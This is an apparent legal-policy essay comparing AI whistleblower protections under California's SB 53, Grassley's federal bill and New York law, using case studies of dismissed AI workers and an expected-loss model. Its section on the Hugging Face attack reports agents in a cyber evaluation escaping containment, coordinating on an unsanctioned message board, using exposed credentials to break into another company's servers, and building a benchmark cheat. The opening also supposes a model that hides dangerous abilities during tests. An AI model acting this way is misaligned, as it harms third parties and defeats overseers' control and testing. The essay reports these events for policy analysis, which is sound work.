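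Suppose a covered employee reads a few odd transcripts and suspects that a model is hiding dangerous abilities during tests. She sincerely believes this could end in catastrophe but has no other evidence. She may use the anonymous channel, but the Institute for Law & AI concludes that she has no retaliation claim under section 1107.1(a) if her manager identifies her and fires her. The Institute thinks companies will often be able to identify anonymous reporters, particularly where few people have access to the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

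She would still have some arguments, though none as secure as an express ban on retaliation. Unmasking her might breach the company's duty to let her report anonymously, and a court may be reluctant to let the company punish her for using a channel that the law required it to provide. She could also bring a claim for dismissal against public policy, a claim that Luskin thinks gives AI employees in California significant rights.

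A looser standard makes sense for internal reports, because a company can check a hunch with little effort and should want to hear it early. But the law invites employees to report hunches without protecting them when they do, which is a drafting error. California could forbid retaliation for any good-faith use of the internal channel and keep the reasonable cause standard for reports to the government. Until then, the monthly updates that the company must give an employee who reports internally could help. If they show that the company's investigation supports her suspicion, she may have reasonable cause to go to the Attorney General.

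### Five warnings under four rules

The table applies four rules to each of five warnings. The rules are SB 53's danger rule, Grassley's bill as written, New York's section 740, and a pure violation rule such as section 1102.5. In every case, the employee is a covered employee under SB 53, has good evidence for her figures, and reports to a permitted recipient. In the first four cases, her company has ignored the danger. In the first three, the model would cause the harm through conduct on SB 53's list, and property damage would be less than $1 billion. "Settled" means the outcome is clear from the text, and "open" means a court would have to decide.

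| Warning | SB 53's danger rule | Grassley's bill | New York's section 740 | Violation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of one incident killing 40 people | Not protected, unless at least 11 more people could be seriously injured (settled) | Probably protected (open) | Probably protected (open) | Not protected without a suspected breach (settled) |
| 1% chance of one incident killing 10,000 people | Severe enough (settled), but 1% may not be "material" (open) | Harm may be too improbable (open) | Harm may be too improbable (open) | Not protected without a suspected breach (settled) |
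| 300 deaths over separate incidents, none with more than 50 casualties | Not protected (settled), but a court may have to decide what counts as one incident (open) | Probably protected (open) | Probably protected (open) | Not protected without a suspected breach (settled) |
| $5 billion cyberattack directed by a human | Not protected if the human supervises throughout (settled); otherwise open | Probably protected if safety or national security is at stake (open) | Depends on the danger to health or safety (open) | Not protected before the attack without another breach (settled); arguable afterwards (open) |
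| Warning before the Hugging Face attack | Not protected if she predicts only what happened (settled); open if she predicts worse | Probably protected as a report of a security vulnerability (open) | Depends on the danger to health or safety (open) | Depends on the company's framework and on computer crime law (open) |

SB 53 excludes a 10% chance of killing 40 people because its threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In practice, an incident that killed 40 people would often seriously injure many others, and 11 serious injuries would bring the total to 51. Forecasts of deaths from an AI model are also too imprecise to distinguish 40 from 55, so an employee whose best guess was 40 might still have reasonable cause to believe in a material risk of more than 50. The Institute's example of 49 deaths is therefore right about the text, but it assumes an unusually precise estimate.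 In a real case, the dispute would more likely be about how wide the employee's margin of error was.

Under Grassley's bill and section 740, she would not need to make that argument. Forty deaths would plainly be a serious consequence, and a one-in-ten chance is hard to dismiss as remote. The Institute notes that New York's law covers significant harm to a single person.

**A 1% chance of killing 10,000 people** means 100 expected deaths, compared with 4 in the previous case (a 10% chance of killing 40). SB 53 has separate tests for severity and probability, and a danger must pass both, regardless of the expected number of deaths. A danger certain to kill exactly 50 people would fail the severity test, but a 2% chance of killing 51 would pass both tests if 2% is material, even though the expected number of deaths is only about one.

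The largest open question in the danger rule is whether a 1% risk is material. A lawyer for the employee could cite *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case in which the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Under that test, a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths would surely be material. The company could reply that *Basic* was about what investors want to know, and that SB 53 already addresses magnitude separately.

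The lower federal standard might not help her much, because the *Chambers* factors count against improbable harms. Those factors should not rule out every 1% risk. Few people would call a dam safe if it had a 1% chance of collapsing and drowning 10,000 people. Engineers can estimate a dam's chance of failure from the record of other dams, but an AI researcher's 1% estimate is mostly judgement. She might do better to describe the safeguard that failed and what the model can do than to give a percentage that the company's lawyers can call improbable.

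If a model helped 30 people with no connection to one another carry out poison attacks that each killed ten people, the 300 deaths would not meet SB 53's threshold, because the harm must *arise from* a single incident. The harm need not all occur in that incident, though, which leaves some room for argument. If a model escaped its developer's control once and then caused deaths in several cities over the following months, an employee could argue that the escape was the incident. An employee couldn't argue this if the deaths were linked only by the model involved.

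Neither Grassley's bill nor section 740 requires the harm to come from a single incident. Section 740, as published by the New York State Senate, covers an employer's "activity, policy or practice," and continuing to sell a model that keeps contributing to deaths fits that description well.

**A $5 billion cyberattack directed by a human** would cause damage five times SB 53's threshold, but the danger rule covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. An employee might argue that the model had evaded its developer's control, since the developer presumably forbids such attacks. A court would probably answer that the attacker evaded the developer's control and that the model did as its user asked. Even if the employee won that argument, she would still need to show a danger to public health or safety, which would be easier if the target were a hospital network than a bank.

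Grassley's bill has no such list, and it covers dangers to national security. According to the text published by the U.S. Senate, it would also protect a report of any federal crime committed during the use of AI, so she would no longer need the danger rule once the attack had begun. Section 1102.5 might also protect a report of the attacker's crime, because it covers information that discloses a violation and does not say the employer must have committed it. Before the attack, the attacker would have committed no crime for her to disclose.

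The AI Whistleblower Initiative proposed closing gaps like this one by adding a catch-all category to SB 53, so that any risk of enough harm would count, however the model caused it. That would cover cases involving a human attacker without lowering the threshold.

Another gap affects covered employees, the staff whom the danger rule was designed to protect. They are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control that kills one person. The company must report such an incident after it happens. But the Institute notes that SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who warns that one is coming, even if she warns only people inside the company, unless the danger also amounts to a catastrophic risk.

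### What an employee could have reported before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face began with OpenAI's tests. According to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report, agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Most of the later activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

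On 8 July, agents got around the controls and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks, and they found login credentials that its users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised part of the company's production systems. They ran code on 41 servers, accessed limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

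METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with another nonprofit, Redwood Research. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it (Greenblatt, 2026).

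The nonprofits' findings cover 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI defined as relevant. The signs that an employee could have reported came earlier, and the account of them is OpenAI's own:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw and did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
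| 5 July | After an outage, responders found an administrator-level compromise of an internal software service and took it offline |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI removed shared credentials from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable paths it knew about |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response." It also says the message board's significance was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. Someone who understood what the agents were doing could therefore have given those leaders important information by reporting it.

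If a security responder had warned on 6 July that resuming the tests would lead the agents to break out again and possibly attack another company, she could easily have defended her belief. Agents had already reached the internet without permission, and an internal service had just been compromised. SB 53 would also have covered the kind of danger she described, since she was predicting that models would evade their developer's control and carry out a cyberattack without human supervision.

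The employee would have had trouble showing that the risk was severe enough. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the attack injured anybody or came close to causing $1 billion in damage, so SB 53's danger rule would not have protected her if she had predicted exactly what happened. It might have protected her if she had given a less accurate warning, that the agents might reach a hospital or a power grid, and could explain why that was a material risk.

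Grassley's bill would have given her a better chance, although perhaps not through its danger rule. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, so its lawyers could argue that it had responded appropriately, and a break-in at another technology company may not endanger public safety. She could instead have relied on the bill's separate protection for reports of an "AI security vulnerability," which would not have required her to estimate any harm. A thief might be able to exploit the same weaknesses that let agents escape their environment. Axios reports that on 19 July OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure and were able to read 956 stored secrets.

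In New York, the same responder would have had to show that the agents endangered public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who already believes that the danger to the public is substantial and specific, and they call her protection under current law unclear. For the responder, a substantial and specific danger would have been the hardest part to establish with the evidence available on 6 July.

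A violation rule might have helped her. She could have checked whether resuming the tests was consistent with OpenAI's published safety framework, which must cover the risk of models circumventing oversight during internal use. She might also have suspected a computer crime. OpenAI reports that on 26 May, in unrelated research work, agents used six exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there. Computer crime laws generally require intent, which is hard to attribute to a model. But according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), prosecutors could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed an AI system's misconduct. An employee who knew about the May activity could have made a similar argument when the tests resumed.

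She could not simply have reported that OpenAI was keeping the problem from the public. Merken and Scarcella, who summarize the law themselves and quote no lawyers, find no broad American requirement to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Narrower rules may apply after an attack. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. They don't discuss SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents, but that duty probably did not apply.

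State officials began asking questions only after the attack was public. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. Merken and Scarcella also describe a federal bill that would require AI developers to report dangerous behavior by their models, such as attempts to escape human control. If Congress passed the bill, an employee whose company had concealed an escape like the ones in May could report a breach of law, even if she did not think anyone would be hurt.

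## Who is protected, where they may report and what remedies they have

Many of the people who test AI models would run into another limit in SB 53 before its severity threshold, which is where critics often start. The security responder who might have warned OpenAI on 6 July would have struggled to show that the danger was large enough for SB 53 to protect her. If she had been a contractor, the size of the danger might not have mattered, because California's danger rule protects only employees. She could also have lost protection by warning a journalist or an outside evaluator instead of her manager.

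### Narrow and broad readings of "covered employee"

A covered employee must be "responsible" for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, but SB 53 does not define that word. The Institute for Law & AI describes a broad and a narrow reading. The broad one covers anyone with some responsibility for information security, since critical safety incidents include a theft of model weights that causes a loss of property. That could be a large share of a company's staff. The narrow one covers only the safety team, or only the members who work on catastrophic risks.

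The Institute thinks the rule probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way. The text supports that view, because legislators who listed stolen model weights among the incidents must have expected security staff to help prevent them. But the word "responsible" must exclude some employees. If a researcher who trains models happens to discover a dangerous ability, her employer could argue that safety was someone else's job, even though she may know more about the ability than anyone on the safety team.

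An employee unsure whether she is covered would have to decide whether to report before any court settled the question. Frontier developers must notify covered employees of their rights, which may help. A company can do this with a poster, but if it sends individual notices, it would find it awkward to argue later that a recipient was not covered.

The definition also affects contracts. SB 53 forbids agreements that stop people from making protected reports, but Luskin points out that this ban also mentions only covered employees. Grassley's bill avoids the problem by protecting all employees, regardless of their duties.

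### Contractors, outside evaluators and former staff

AI companies often hire contractors to run safety evaluations and to red-team models, which means attacking them in search of flaws. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers contractors. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee.

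A contractor who tests an AI developer's models may have a reasonable argument that she is legally an employee. California's Labor Code generally presumes that a person who works for pay is an employee unless the company proves, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. An AI developer would have trouble proving that about testing its own models. But the presumption has many exceptions, and the company would point out that legislators removed contractors from SB 53 shortly before passing it.

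Grassley's original bill covers contractors, as Luskin reads it, although Sayidali and colleagues say the later amendment added them. The text published by the U.S. Senate defines a covered individual to include "an independent contractor, including a former independent contractor," and forbids retaliating against contractors through the terms of their work.

Outside evaluators are harder to classify. A self-employed biologist whom OpenAI pays to test a model would be an independent contractor under the bill. A METR researcher is METR's employee, so the bill would clearly stop METR from punishing her. The bill also forbids employers to discriminate "directly or indirectly," and she could argue that this stops OpenAI from pressing METR to take her off a project. But if OpenAI simply stopped working with METR, METR would probably have no claim, because the bill protects individuals. SB 53 gives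 evaluators no protection, even when they help a government investigation.

The bill also protects former employees and covers the terms of "post-employment," so it could help a departed researcher whose company threatened her equity, as OpenAI once threatened Kokotajlo's. SB 53 is less clear about former employees, since they are no longer responsible for anything at the company. A researcher could sue if the company fired her for a report, but perhaps not if it punished her for a report she made after leaving.

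Neither law protects whistleblowers' relatives, but the EU's Whistleblower Directive does. The Institute thinks this gap could strongly discourage reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

### Which developers meet the size tests

SB 53's danger rule applies only if the employer is a frontier developer. In January 2026, the Institute counted OpenAI as the only large frontier developer. xAI is now almost certainly one too, because it has since become a subsidiary of SpaceX and SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million threshold.

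Google, Meta and Anthropic also earn far more than $500 million a year, so whether SB 53 applies to them depends on whether they have begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations. It would be surprising if none had done so by late 2026, but outsiders can't confirm it, and an employee may need internal training records to prove that the law applies to her employer. Under Grassley's bill, she would not need to know how much computing power the company used.

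### Inside the company

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger either to someone with authority over them or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. They must give an employee who uses it monthly updates on their investigation and response, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the employee accuses an officer or director, the developer need not share the report with the accused.

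The quarterly updates are probably the most useful part, because they make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. But the law does not specify who must run the channel. The Institute for Law & AI worries that a company could let it be run by in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive whom an employee might want to report. It is also unclear whether companies will open the channel to other staff. Those staff would probably be protected if they used it to report a breach of law, since section 1102.5 covers reports to colleagues with authority to investigate.

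Grassley's bill protects similar internal reports but does not require companies to create a channel, answer the employee or tell the board.

### Outside the company

For reports outside the company, SB 53's danger rule names only "the Attorney General" and "a federal authority." Luskin finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The ambiguity hardly matters, because the federal attorney general would count as a federal authority.

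Reports to Congress are less clearly protected. SB 53 does not define "federal authority," and both Luskin and the Institute doubt that the term clearly includes members of Congress. A covered employee who described a catastrophic risk to Grassley's office might therefore have no claim under SB 53. His bill expressly covers reports to any member or committee of Congress, and it also protects people who testify or assist in an official investigation.

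Neither law expressly protects an employee who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent and the authorities have ignored her. The EU's directive protects public disclosures in some emergencies. Keeping reports confidential is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but it leaves an employee dependent on an agency that may lack the staff or the power to act.

### New York's appeal and California's lawsuit

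In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices. Her appeal covers anyone with relevant inside knowledge and does not name a company or an investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Workers can file complaints anonymously. The law firm briefing on Mondaq warns companies to expect complaints from current and former employees and contractors.

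The appeal invites reports from more people than SB 53 protects, and it does not itself give anyone a retaliation claim. A worker in New York can rely on section 740, which also covers contractors. A covered employee in San Francisco would be in a weaker position if she told New York's attorney general about a danger that broke no law, because SB 53 protects outside reports only to California's attorney general or a federal authority. If she suspected a violation, section 1102.5 would probably protect her, since it covers reports to a government or law enforcement agency. She might do better to send the warning to California's attorney general first.

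James's office is also trying to build the expertise to judge these reports. On 17 November it announced an AI enforcement unit. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes it as apparently the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. The office was still hiring lawyers for the unit.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has meanwhile tested how much he can do with laws that predate SB 53 by suing OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws on its title page. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was foreseeable. In the Associated Press'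 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

The Institute worries that Bonta has no clear mandate to act on dangers that don't involve breaking a law. That will matter less if a court accepts his nuisance claim. The ruling could also help employees. California defines public nuisance by statute, so an employee who reported reckless testing could argue that she suspected a violation and that section 1102.5 protected her. She would not have to be a covered employee or predict 50 casualties. Her employer would respond that nuisance law is too vague for every safety worry to count as a suspected violation, and a court might agree.

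### Remedies after retaliation

Luskin's other main criticism is that SB 53 does not spell out the usual remedies. The table compares SB 53's whistleblower section with Grassley's bill.

| Remedy | SB 53's danger rule | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Shifts to the employer once the employee shows that her report contributed to the punishment | The same, under procedures from aviation law |
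| Relief before a final decision | Court injunction | Preliminary Labor Department order |
| Reinstatement | Not spelled out | Yes, with seniority |
| Back pay | Not spelled out | Double, with interest |
| Other damages | Not spelled out | Compensatory damages |
| Attorney fees | Court may award them | Yes |
| Agreements that require arbitration | Not banned | Unenforceable |

The burden of proof is the same in both and strongly favors employees. Suppose a company fires a researcher two weeks after she reports a danger and says it was for poor performance. She has to show that her report was probably one of the reasons, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. A few critical emails written after her report probably wouldn't meet that standard, but records of problems from the previous year might.

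Injunctions are another strength of SB 53. Luskin explains that a court can grant one if it finds reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and that an appeal does not automatically suspend it. The court must also consider whether refusing an injunction would discourage other employees from asserting their rights. A safety researcher who is dismissed loses access that day to the systems she was worried about, so a quick order could help her more than money several years later.

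A dismissed employee can get back pay, compensatory damages and punitive damages even though, as Luskin points out, SB 53's whistleblower section mentions none of them. The Institute for Law & AI reads SB 53 as applying the Labor Code's existing remedies, and says that a whistleblower who sues would be entitled to damages as well as an injunction. Under section 98.7 of the code, the state's Labor Commissioner can order a company to rehire a worker and pay her lost wages. An employee can also sue for wrongful discharge against public policy, which allows punitive damages in serious cases. SB 53 makes its remedies cumulative, so she can pursue several at once.

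It is somewhat uncertain whether an employee who reports only a danger, not a violation, can recover damages. Section 1102.5 clearly allows damages for retaliation over reports of violations, whereas section 1107.1 mentions successful lawsuits and attorney fees but not damages. It would be odd if legislators had let employees sue and recover their lawyers' fees but not their lost salary. Still, companies could litigate the point, as Luskin predicts.

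The $10,000 penalty is a weak deterrent. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, it is 0.002% of that revenue. Section 1102.5 also imposes the penalty for violations of "this section," so it may not apply to retaliation over a report that alleges only danger. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for large developers that break its transparency rules, so a company could pay far more for hiding an incident than for punishing the employee who reported it. The damages and publicity from a lawsuit would probably deter a company more than the $10,000 penalty.

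Grassley's bill is more generous, but its deadlines could mislead employees. An employee must first complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court, with a right to a jury trial, only if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years for the court case, or three from when she learned the relevant facts, but the aviation procedures it borrows give workers only 90 days to file the original complaint. Unless Congress clarified the deadline, an employee who relied on the longer period could lose her claim.

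### Arbitration

Many American companies require employees to agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Grassley's bill would make these agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers. SB 53 doesn't ban them, but California probably couldn't have banned them effectively, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements. Luskin's complaint describes the law fairly, but only Congress can fully address it.

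In June 2026, a lawyer for SpaceX, xAI's parent, asked a federal appeals court to revive the company's bid to arbitrate claims by eight former employees, who say SpaceX fired them for complaining about Elon Musk's sexually charged posts (Clough, 2026, *Fired SpaceX Workers Can't Dodge Arbitration, 9th Circ. Told*). A federal law exempts sexual harassment disputes from forced arbitration, but SpaceX argued that the employees had not adequately alleged sexual harassment. AI safety disputes have no similar exemption.

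Arbitration would also slow the development of the law. Private arbitrators do not set precedents, so employees could wait years to learn what "responsible" or "material" means in SB 53.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

On 9 June 2026 a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Kim says Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and his supervisor, fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to company leaders. He alleges he had repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

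Kim cannot use SB 53 because it took effect more than three months after his dismissal. Under section 1102.5, he would have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe he was disclosing a violation of law, that he told someone with the necessary authority, and that the disclosure contributed to his dismissal. The timing helps him show that it contributed. Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer from retaliating because it believes an employee "may disclose" a violation, so he could argue that Ba fired him to stop the presentation. xAI could still win if it clearly proved that it would have dismissed him anyway.

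The content of Kim's warnings may be harder to fit under section 1102.5. A prediction that careless work will eventually lead to crime is not obviously a disclosure of a violation. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* describes a more concrete allegation, that Ba tried to avoid an audit required by European Union rules by misrepresenting metrics for a model called Grok Code 1. Section 1102.5 does not cover breaches of EU law, so Kim would need to connect the episode to an American law or base his wrongful discharge claim on a broader public policy. He is seeking compensatory and punitive damages.

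SB 53 might not have protected Kim even if it had been in force. He led work on tools for post-training, when developers refine a model's behavior, so xAI could have disputed whether he was a covered employee. His warning about weapons of mass destruction might have met the catastrophic threshold if he had evidence about a particular model, but his complaints about bias would not have.

### The executive OpenAI dismissed in January

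Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, was the safety executive whose dismissal Sayidali and colleagues describe. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT users have sexually explicit conversations. She also told coworkers that she thought OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation content were too weak, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*.

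According to *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026), the executive calls the accusation against her "absolutely false." OpenAI denies that her objections played any part in her dismissal.

If Beiermeister sued, SB 53's danger rule would almost certainly not help her, whatever her job title, because her concerns did not involve a catastrophic risk. Under section 1102.5, she would need to show that she had reasonable cause to believe OpenAI was breaking a law, such as one on child exploitation material, and that she told a manager or someone else with the authority to fix the problem. A general objection to the product would not be enough. Grassley's bill would let her argue that the company had failed to respond to a specific danger to children's safety, even if it had broken no law.

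She would then have to show that her objections contributed to the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues say it is almost impossible to prove that the firing was retaliation. That seems too pessimistic, because she would not have to disprove OpenAI's explanation. If she showed that her objections played some part, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint alone. The result would probably depend on when the colleague complained, how OpenAI investigated, and how it had treated other executives facing similar accusations.

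### Reports to an outside evaluator

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email, which she says the company had authorised her to do for recruiting.

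The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI said in a statement that an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack, and Forlini reports that it has not disclosed its specific reasons.

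If Korbak's account is right, he would still have to show that he disclosed a qualifying danger or a suspected violation, and his public explanation is about how he communicated, not a particular warning. Even a warning of an imminent catastrophe would face another problem if he gave it only to METR, which is not a government agency, his manager or another OpenAI employee. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Section 1102.5 protects reports that are part of an employee's duties, but only if they are made to a listed recipient. He would have a stronger claim if he had raised the same concern with his managers and could show that this contributed to his dismissal.

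Grassley's bill might give Korbak broader protection. It protects reports to an "individual working for the employer" whom the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate misconduct. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the attack, so Korbak could argue that METR's investigators were working for OpenAI in that sense. OpenAI could answer that METR was supposed to be independent. Legislators could remove the doubt by explicitly protecting reports to evaluators whom a developer has appointed.

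## Does protection tied to the stakes make resistance likelier when a pause is due?

The workers in these disputes had all spoken up before they lost their jobs. A whistleblower law also has to influence people who are still deciding whether to speak, which it can do only by changing what they expect to happen if they do. Their decision matters most when a developer is close to a pause threshold. The company could lose its lead over competitors if it stops, so managers have a strong motive to find reasons to continue, and few outsiders know enough to object.

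SB 53's danger rule protects an employee only when the stakes are very high. In principle, that should encourage employees to resist the decisions that most need resisting, but the protection may be weakest in those cases because an employee's disagreement with her managers is usually about how great the danger is.

### What an employee stands to lose

A simple model shows how legal protection could affect her decision:

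Expected loss from reporting = r × C × (1 − s × a)

Here r is the chance that the company retaliates, C is the loss retaliation would cause her, s is the share of that loss that legal remedies would make up, and a is the chance that a court would rule that the law protects her report.

Suppose r is 0.5, C is $2 million (roughly the equity Kokotajlo put at risk) and s is 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured them for AI employees. Her expected loss is then $0.9 million if a is 0.2 and $0.6 million if a is 0.8.

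The severity threshold affects an employee's expected loss by changing a. A covered employee whose test results show that a model could help kill thousands of people might put a at 0.8 under SB 53. If she instead reports a danger to 30 people, and no breach of law, a is close to zero and her expected loss is close to the full $1 million. Under Grassley's bill, a would probably differ less between the two reports.

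A better chance of protection is worth little if the remedies are poor, as the same illustrative figures show:

| Share of the cost that remedies restore (s) | Expected loss if a = 0.2 | Expected loss if a = 0.8 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.98 million | $0.92 million | $0.06 million |
| 0.5 | $0.90 million | $0.60 million | $0.30 million |
| 0.9 | $0.82 million | $0.28 million | $0.54 million |

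Lowering the severity threshold would change very little for employees if the legislature left remedies weak. Even an employee certain of protection would expect to lose $0.5 million if remedies covered only half the cost.

Protection could also reduce r, because a company's lawyers may advise against firing someone who would probably win in court. If r fell to 0.3 while a rose to 0.8, the expected loss would be $0.36 million. Deterrence may be more valuable than compensation, because the employee keeps her job and her access to the model.

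An employee's decision to report also depends on what she thinks the report could achieve. Someone who believes a model may kill thousands of people already has a powerful reason to speak, and might do so without protection, as Kokotajlo's refusal to sign suggests. The law makes the most difference to people who are close to undecided, such as an employee who would accept an expected loss of $0.7 million but not $0.9 million.

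This is a reason to doubt that protection should rise with the stakes. Conscience is likely to be a weaker motive when the danger is moderate, and SB 53's danger rule offers no protection in those cases. But a moderate danger is also less likely to justify a pause, so the argument supports a lower threshold in general more than it supports one designed around pauses.

### Evidence from other workplaces

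The best evidence that these costs affect reporting comes from workplace safety. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Employees responded by filing more safety complaints with the regulator. The increases also led the regulator to find more violations and impose more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. The effects appeared mainly in firms where retaliation was more likely, judging by their employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. The model predicts this pattern, because reducing C saves an employee more when r is high.

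The effect probably has the same direction for AI employees, but its size may differ. Unemployment benefits replace part of a wage for a limited time, whereas an AI researcher may be risking equity worth several years' salary. She may also find another job much faster than a factory worker would. The workers in the study could complain to an agency that enforces detailed safety rules, which AI employees mostly can't do.

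Johnson, Schwab and Koval studied legal protection rather than generous benefits. They found that statutes against retaliatory firing improved workplace safety, but only when employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them. This is discouraging for SB 53, whose penalty for retaliation is small. Grassley's bill looks somewhat better because it provides double back pay, though even that is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

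That study measured safety rather than the number of reports. Workers may have complained more, or employers may have taken more care because they knew workers could complain. Either effect would be welcome at an AI company, but only the first would make employees more likely to resist a decision.

Protection can't influence employees who don't know about it. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programs and may doubt whether regulators will investigate. Their paper examines whether the Occupational Safety and Health Administration receives more tips after publicising enforcement actions.

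The expected-loss model leaves out these doubts because it counts only losses. An employee who thinks nobody will act on her report has little reason to accept any loss. In California, she might have wondered whether the state would confront such a valuable industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway. His lawsuit may do more to convince employees that somebody will read their reports than the notices SB 53 requires companies to post.

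In *The incentives matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel used experimental surveys of a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees to compare monetary rewards, protection, duties to report and liability for staying silent. They found that offering money can reduce reporting. One explanation is that payment crowds out the wish to do the right thing. If so, rewards, which neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers, might be a particularly bad idea for AI employees who already fear a disaster.

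The surveys covered illegal conduct, and people may not act as they said they would in a survey when their own careers are at stake. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law also cannot tell herself that she is helping to enforce the rules. She might therefore respond more strongly to explicit protection than someone reporting fraud, but that is a guess.

Research on fraud gives a reason to want more reports. Sussek, citing a 2010 study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, writes that auditors, regulators and investors probably uncover only a small share of corporate misconduct, while employees can learn about it through their daily work. The argument seems even stronger for an unreleased AI model, because investors can read a company's accounts but its test results may never be seen by anyone outside. Sussek also lists harms to whistleblowers that no court can easily repair, such as shunning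 by colleagues and verbal abuse. In the model, these harms raise C and lower s.

There is surprisingly little data on what happens to whistleblowers. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, noted the lack of large-sample evidence and studied up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government. It used lawsuits, a professional networking site and background checks to examine their careers, finances and social lives. Those whistleblowers could receive part of any money recovered, so their experience would be a poor guide to what an AI employee should expect.

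None of these studies compares a law with a high severity threshold to one with a low threshold or none. They support the general idea that people report more when retaliation would harm them less. The claim that SB 53's threshold would encourage or discourage resistance at the right moment still rests on reasoning about how employees and companies behave near a pause.

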